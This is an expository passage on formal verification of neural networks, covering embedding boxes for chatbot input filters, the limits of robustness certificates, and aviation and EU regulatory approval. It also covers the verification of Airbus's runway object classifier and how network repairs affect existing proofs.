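With text, even deciding what a perturbation set contains is difficult. The safeNLP benchmark, still part of the competition in 2026, uses two small networks that could screen messages before they reach a chatbot. One recognises questions about whether the user is talking to a machine, and the other medical queries. Each sentence is represented by an embedding, a list of 30 numbers, and the verifier must show that a network recognises every point in a box of embeddings. The designers drew each box around variants of one question, with typing errors, changed words or new phrasing.

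α,β-CROWN settled all 1,080 of these problems in 2025, so the proofs are no longer the hard part. Casadio, Dinkar and colleagues (2024), in *NLP Verification*, studied which sentences such boxes contain. They compared boxes drawn around variants with plain cubes drawn around each original question. To see whether the boxes and cubes cover new wording, they generated 144,500 further variants of the questions about machines and 11,209 of the medical queries.

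| Set around each question | Network | Machine: sets proved | Machine: new variants inside | Medical: sets proved | Medical: new variants inside |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cube, ε = 0.005 | ordinary | 88.67% | 1.95% | 97.86% | 0.09% |
| Cube, ε = 0.05 | ordinary | 1.79% | 38.47% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Box around variants | ordinary | 11.69% | 47.67% | 61.57% | 28.74% |
| Box around variants | trained on attacks within the boxes | 45.12% | 47.67% | 82.24% | 28.74% |

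The smallest cubes are easy to verify but nearly empty. For the medical queries, they contained ten of the 11,209 new variants. *ANTONIO* (2023), which presents the tool behind these experiments, warns that some proofs give no more assurance than measuring the network's accuracy. That is a fair description of a cube that contains only the sentence it was drawn around. (Casadio and colleagues checked these cubes with ERAN and the other sets with Marabou, which can prove more.)

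Boxes around variants do better on both counts than the larger cubes, but the verifier proved a smaller share of the boxes than of the smallest cubes. The boxes for the questions about machines fill less than 10⁻²² per cent of the region spanned by the training sentences, yet they contain almost half of the new variants. Volume is therefore a poor guide to how many real inputs a proof covers, and the same may be true of the tiny fractions quoted for images.

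The coverage figures are still too favorable. They count variants inside any box, including boxes the verifier didn't prove, and it proved fewer than half of the boxes for the questions about machines. The new variants also came from the same questions as the boxes and mostly from the same kinds of edit. An entirely new phrasing of the question may well fall outside every box.

A box can also contain sentences that don't belong there. One of the original questions was "i really like too chat to a human. are you one?" The language model Vicuna rephrased it as "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?", which is no longer a question about the chatbot's identity. If the rephrased sentence's embedding falls inside a proved box, the filter is guaranteed to misclassify it. Casadio and colleagues call this an embedding error, and the fault is in the specification, not the proof.

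The harm from this depends on which class the proof concerns. If the filter blocks medical queries and the box belongs to that class, an embedding error makes the chatbot refuse a harmless question. If the box belongs to a class the chatbot may answer, a dangerous question could get through with a proof that it is safe. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class the filter has to catch.

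### A stable answer can be wrong

An image classifier can also give the same wrong answer throughout a perturbation set. Certified accuracy excludes such cases for test images because those images are labelled, but a GloRo Net can misclassify a new input and still issue a valid certificate.

Certificates rule out one cause of error, a small change that flips the answer. They weren't designed to establish the right label, and ordinary tests measure how often the answers are right. If a person has checked the label of one input, and the true class is the same throughout the perturbation set, a proof shows that the network is right on every input in the set, although the person checked only one. The proof establishes neither condition. The second is hardly in doubt for a change of two brightness levels per pixel, but it needs care for sentences. Casadio and colleagues, for example, didn't insert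 negations into the medical queries, because "no pain when straightening knee" may not belong in the same class as the original complaint.

Some images have more than one right label. Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Relaxing Local Robustness*, give the example of a satellite photograph that shows both a highway and a pasture. Forcing a network to keep these classes apart makes it reject images for which either label would do. They propose certifying a short list of labels instead. Suppose a network scores "leopard" at 5.0, "jaguar" at 4.8 and "bus" at 1.0, and a permitted change to the image can shift the gap between any two scores by at most 1. "Jaguar" may then overtake "leopard", so the network can't certify "leopard" alone. But both cats still score above "bus", so it can safely answer "leopard or jaguar".

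The developer can also specify which labels may appear together, for example by allowing only labels from the same group in CIFAR-100, which has 20 groups of related classes. Leino and Fredrikson found that, on data with many similar or overlapping classes, networks trained for these weaker guarantees rejected fewer images and had higher certified accuracy. The developer has to decide which confusions are acceptable for each application, since confusing two labels may be harmless in a photo archive but not in a car.

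## Certificates and repairs in safety approval, from 2021

The word "certify" has two meanings in this field. Researchers certify a prediction by proving that the label stays the same for every input in a perturbation set, which anyone with a sound verifier can do. An aviation authority certifies an aircraft by making a legal decision that it may fly, and that decision covers the whole product, including its sensors, maintenance and crew training.

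A safety case connects the two. It is a structured argument that a system is acceptably safe for a stated use in a stated environment, with evidence for each step. For a classifier that warns pilots about objects on the runway, the argument might rest on five claims:

- In service, the camera delivers the kind of images that the developers planned for.
- On such images, the classifier names the object correctly often enough.
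- Small changes to an image do not alter a correct answer.
- The computer in the aircraft runs the same network that the developers analysed.
- When the classifier is wrong anyway, the pilot or another system notices in time.

A certificate supports the third claim, and only around the inputs checked. An authority could accept every certificate in the file and still reject the product because the evidence for the first claim is weak. It could also approve a product without certificates if the last claim is strong enough. Nobody has settled how much evidence is enough. NASA (2024) collected the evidence needed to assure machine-learnt components in aircraft, but called its further suggestions preliminary.

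### Aviation looks for a way to approve trained networks

Engineers normally justify flight software by tracing each piece of code to a written requirement. They can't do this for the weights of a neural network, which come from training examples. In April 2021 a joint committee of SAE International and EUROCAE, two bodies that write technical standards for aviation, published a statement of concerns about this gap.

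EASA, the European Union's aviation safety agency, and the equipment maker Collins Aerospace then studied whether formal methods could fill part of it. Their report of April 2023, summarised in EASA's *IPC Project ForMuLA*, concludes that formal methods can assess a model's stability, robustness and compliance with intended behaviour. These assessments address several key objectives in EASA's guidance on machine learning. Collins Aerospace (2023) described formal methods as an "anticipated means of compliance", a way of showing that a product meets a rule.

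The report's demonstration was modest. Its network estimated how much longer a mechanical bearing would last, so it predicted a number rather than a class. Maintenance crews on the ground used the estimate, and nobody relied on it during a flight. The report recommends no particular method or tool, and EASA concedes that the tools need further development before they can handle larger models. A Collins network of this kind was still among the benchmarks in the 2025 verification competition, according to Kaulen and colleagues.

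EASA passed the results on to MLEAP, a research project it ran with Airbus Protect, LNE and Numalis. EASA chose three test cases: transcribing air traffic control radio, avoiding collisions between drones, and inspecting equipment with a camera. The drone test used ACAS Xu, the system analysed with Reluplex in 2017. EASA's *MLEAP final deliverable* still refers to several areas that need more research to find "efficient and practicable means of compliance". EASA expects the findings to support its rulemaking on AI and its work with EUROCAE.

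The industry standard has taken longer. Kaakai, Dmitriev and colleagues (2022) presented the development process that would form its core in *Toward a Machine Learning Development Lifecycle for Product Certification and Approval*. The standard, then called AS6983, is now ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft until mid-September. That summer, SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) gave June 2026 as the target for publication. It is unclear whether they met it. EUROCAE also planned to publish a document with supporting information in June 2027, so developers may have to wait longer for detailed help in applying the standard.

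### An international standard for formal methods

ISO/IEC 24029-2, *Assessment of the robustness of neural networks – Part 2* (ISO/IEC, 2023), is a general standard for using formal methods on neural networks. It was published in August 2023 and explains how to select, apply and manage these methods. It also states that statistics can demonstrate that a system keeps its performance when conditions vary, but that proving this takes some form of formal analysis.

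Under the standard, developers start with a domain, the set of inputs the network is meant to handle, which they must describe by clearly defined attributes. For a face recognition system, these might be a minimum size of 40 by 40 pixels and at least 70% of the face in view. The training data should be representative of the inputs the network will receive in use.

Developers can then state a stability criterion. A classifier meets it if a decision holds for every input in a domain, not just for a set of examples. If the domain is the perturbation set of one image, the criterion is local robustness. The developer must state at least the set of inputs, the set of outputs and the expected property. A complete certificate also needs the exact weights and the arithmetic, which the clause on stability criteria omits. Anyone who uses a criterion to compare two networks must use the same task, domain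 and objective for both.

ISO/IEC recommend, but do not require, such a criterion for any decision that a neural network makes, including classification. A standard of this kind binds a company only if a law, a contract or an authority refers to it. The text states that a local guarantee does not extend to other samples. It also mentions difficulties with large networks but calls formal methods applicable to all types of neural network, whereas complete verifiers in the 2025 competition handled only very small transformers.

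### What European law requires

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and to perform consistently throughout their life. They must be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Where appropriate, developers must also take measures against adversarial examples. The article doesn't set a value of ε or a minimum certified accuracy, and it doesn't mention formal proof.

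These duties do not apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment, in force since 27 July 2026, postpones them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date is for AI built into products that other EU safety laws already cover. The Act applies to aircraft indirectly, by requiring the Commission to take the Act's requirements into account when it writes aviation rules.

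Harmonised standards can make such general duties concrete, because a developer who follows one is presumed to comply with the part of the law it covers. So far, none seems to require formal proof. ISO and IEC prepared ISO/IEC 24029-2 with the European committee for AI standards, but this does not make it a harmonised standard, and it describes how to use formal methods without requiring them. A developer could therefore offer a certificate as evidence of robustness under Article 15, or could rely on tests and attacks.

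### A classifier for objects on the runway

Airbus has tried formal analysis on one of its own prototypes. In *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*, Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) analysed a network that classifies objects near a taxiing aircraft as aircraft, vehicle, person or nothing. The images came from videos Airbus recorded on 400 flights. The team cropped grey-scale images of 224 by 224 pixels from the videos and shrank them to 32 by 32 for the network, which had about 8,000 ReLUs. The network classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3%.

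They checked these 1,145 images against three kinds of change. Noise may alter each pixel independently by up to ε, which gives the usual ℓ∞ set. Brightness adds the same number b to every pixel. Contrast multiplies each pixel's distance from a fixed grey level μ by the same number c. If x′ is the original image, the changed pixels are

- brightness: xᵢ = x′ᵢ + b, with b between −β and β
- contrast: xᵢ = μ + c·(x′ᵢ − μ), with c between 1 − γ and 1 + γ.

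The verifier, Marabou, did not support brightness or contrast changes directly, so the team added a layer in front of the network to compute these formulas. For contrast, the only input to the extended network is c, and the original pixels become fixed weights. For brightness, the original pixels can remain inputs, so the verifier can allow noise at the same time. Contrast and noise can't be combined this way because c would multiply an unknown pixel value, and the verifier handles only linear operations.

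Each image needed verdicts for 30 combinations of noise and brightness. The team could skip many of the checks because a proof also covers every smaller change, and a counterexample also applies to every larger one. Their program starts with the most noise and the least brightness change. If the verifier finds a counterexample, every larger brightness change also fails at that noise level, so the program moves to the next lower noise level. If the verifier returns a proof, all lower noise levels are safe at that brightness, so the program moves to the next larger brightness change. Following the border between proofs and counterexamples in this way took about 12 verifier calls per image.

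A single call could run for up to 6.25 hours, and the analysis of one image for up to 80 hours. For noise and brightness, 48 images exceeded the overall limit, which left 1,097. The table shows each kind of change separately, with pixel values from 0 to 1.

| Change | Proved | Violated | No verdict | Mean time per proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, β = 0.1 | 1,073 | 24 | 0 | 80 s |
| Brightness, β = 0.3 | 1,013 | 84 | 0 | 70 s |
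| Brightness, β = 0.5 | 958 | 139 | 0 | 84 s |
| Contrast, γ = 0.1 | 1,103 | 42 | 0 | 19 s |
| Contrast, γ = 0.5 | 839 | 306 | 0 | 29 s |
| Contrast, γ = 0.9 | 241 | 901 | 3 | 64 s |
| Noise, ε = 0.05 | 235 | 325 | 537 | 5 min |
| Noise, ε = 0.1 | 14 | 829 | 254 | 31 min |
| Noise, ε = 0.15 | 4 | 1,036 | 57 | 39 min |

Certified accuracy over all 1,342 test images is 75.5% for brightness changes of up to 0.3, but only 17.5% for noise of up to 0.05. Noise is also much harder to verify because it has 1,024 unknowns, compared with one for a brightness or contrast change. At that noise level, almost half of the images got no verdict.

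Elboher and colleagues find it somewhat reassuring that the network is more robust to changes in brightness and contrast than to noise, since a manufacturer can reduce camera noise but can't control the weather or the time of day. The brightness result follows partly from the definitions. Adding 0.1 to every pixel is one of the changes that noise of size 0.1 allows, so every brightness failure is also a noise failure at the same size, and the network could not have done worse on brightness than on noise.

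The sets also differ from what a camera would record. In an overexposed picture, bright areas reach white and lose their detail, but the brightness formula keeps adding b past white, so its proofs don't cover such a picture. For contrast, γ = 0.9 lets c fall to 0.1, which leaves an almost uniform grey image. Many of the 901 violations may be cases where a person would also misclassify the image, which would be a fault in the specification.

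The team did not report repairing this network. They say that Airbus will not use it in products in this form, and that more robust models are being developed, partly with the help of such analyses. They planned to verify larger networks with sharper images, and to use a version of Marabou that produces proofs that a separate program can check.

### What a repair does to the file

If a developer repairs a network, the certificates in the safety case, the accuracy measured in tests and any allowance for rounding errors are all still based on the old weights. Wurm says a repair should aim for a patch small enough that the rest of the safety case remains valid.

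Even a small, targeted repair can make an old certificate false. Suppose the file for the two-input classifier from the first section contains a certificate that the label is B wherever each coordinate is within 0.2 of (2, 0.5). This is correct for the original weight w = 2, because B leads by at least 0.2 throughout the square. The retraining loop lowered w to 1.4 to remove the failures around (1, 1). At (1.8, 0.7), A now scores 2.5 and B scores 2.04, so the old certificate is false for the repaired network, even though the repair has its own valid proof.

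A developer may be able to keep some certificates without running the verifier again, for example by using the spare margin in the old proof. Around (1, 1) with ε = 0.3, the original network had a margin of at least 0.3, and the second ReLU, which w multiplies, never exceeds 0.6. Changing w by less than 0.5 in either direction reduces the margin by less than 0.3, so the label stays the same. The actual repair changed w by 0.6, which is too much for this check, so the certificate needs a new proof.

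How much must be verified again also depends on the type of repair. REASSURE adds local patches and doesn't change the output where they are zero. In exact arithmetic, a certificate therefore still holds if every patch is zero throughout its perturbation set. This is easy to check for patches on the raw input, but harder when the patch is attached to a hidden layer, as it was for AlexNet. An edit to the last layer changes the scores for many more inputs, but it doesn't change the hidden units, so the verifier can keep its bounds for them and recompute only the last step.

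If a whole range of weights were certified in advance, later repairs within that range would need no new proofs. Manufacturers have another reason to want such certificates, because radiation can flip a bit in memory and analog chips store every weight slightly inaccurately. But Wurm shows that certifying a range is a harder kind of problem. As in the general repair problem, unknown weights multiply unknown values, so the mixed-integer programs that verifiers use can't express the problem at a manageable size unless two complexity classes that researchers believe to be different are the same.

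Restricting the weights to a narrower range does not remove this difficulty. Wurm shows that it arises even in networks without ReLUs, where ordinary verification is easy. The result concerns errors in many weights at once, and it is still unknown how hard the problem is for a single faulty weight. In practice, designers protect stored weights with redundancy and error-correcting memory instead.

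### Reusing old proofs

When a certificate does need a new proof, the verifier can start from the old one. In the two-input example, the old proof for (1, 1) at ε = 0.3 split the square into the cases x₁ ≤ x₂ and x₁ ≥ x₂, and the same split works after the repair. The first case is unchanged, with a margin of at least 0.9. In the second case, the margin is now −0.4x₁ + 2.4x₂ − 0.5, which is at least 0.66. Finding a good split usually takes most of the time in a large network, so reusing one can save a lot of work. The new proof is as reliable as any other, provided the verifier recalculates the bounds in each case with the new weights.

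Several groups have built on this idea. Some methods transfer work between similar images, and others between an original network and an updated one, as *Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (2023) does. Bosman and colleagues note that each of these methods relies on one kind of similarity, so they looked for a general method in the optimiser that the verifier uses.

Their method, called warm-starting, uses mixed-integer programs like those of Tjeng and colleagues. The optimiser, SYMPHONY, saves the tree of cases from a solved problem and starts the next problem from that tree. For each case, the old solution includes a bound that is a simple formula in the constants of the constraints. If only ε changes, only those constants change, so the optimiser can put the new values into the formula and get a valid bound immediately. If the weights change, the coefficients change too, so the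 old bounds may be wrong and the optimiser can reuse only the layout of the tree.

The tests used three fully connected digit classifiers and ten images, with a one-hour limit per problem. The table combines the results for the three networks and counts each timeout as one hour.

| What changed | Pairs of problems | Mean time from scratch | Mean time with a warm start | Pairs that became slower |
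|---|---|---|---|---|
| ε, both problems proved | 1,780 | 605 s | 41 s | 23 |
| ε, both problems violated | 120 | 142 s | 731 s | 116 |
| The image | 231 | 1,560 s | 230 s | 30 |
| The network | 133 | 978 s | 350 s | 43 |

Warm starts helped most when only ε changed and the label held in both problems. Starting from a proved problem also settled 170 problems with a different ε that had previously timed out. When both problems had counterexamples, reusing the old tree made almost every run slower. This matters little in practice, because an attack usually finds such counterexamples much faster than a general optimiser does.

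In the last row, which is the closest to a repair, the average time fell by 64%, but a third of the pairs became slower. Most of the gain came from problems that had timed out before. The comparison is also imperfect, because the two networks in each pair had different designs, while a repaired network usually differs from the original in only some of its weights. Bosman and colleagues expect more of the old work to remain useful after such a small change, but they did not test this.

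The savings may also be smaller with a better verifier. SYMPHONY timed out on more than half of the original problems for two of the three networks, and it crashed in 69 of the warm-started runs. The team chose it because it is open-source and supports warm starts directly, and they leave adding the method to verifiers such as α,β-CROWN for later work.

Such savings would matter for a file as large as the runway classifier's, which took 17,146 verifier calls. After a repair, a developer could first recheck the certificates that had the least spare margin, since these are the most likely to fail. A counterexample to any of them would show that the repair needs more work before the developer starts the long verifier calls for the noise proofs.
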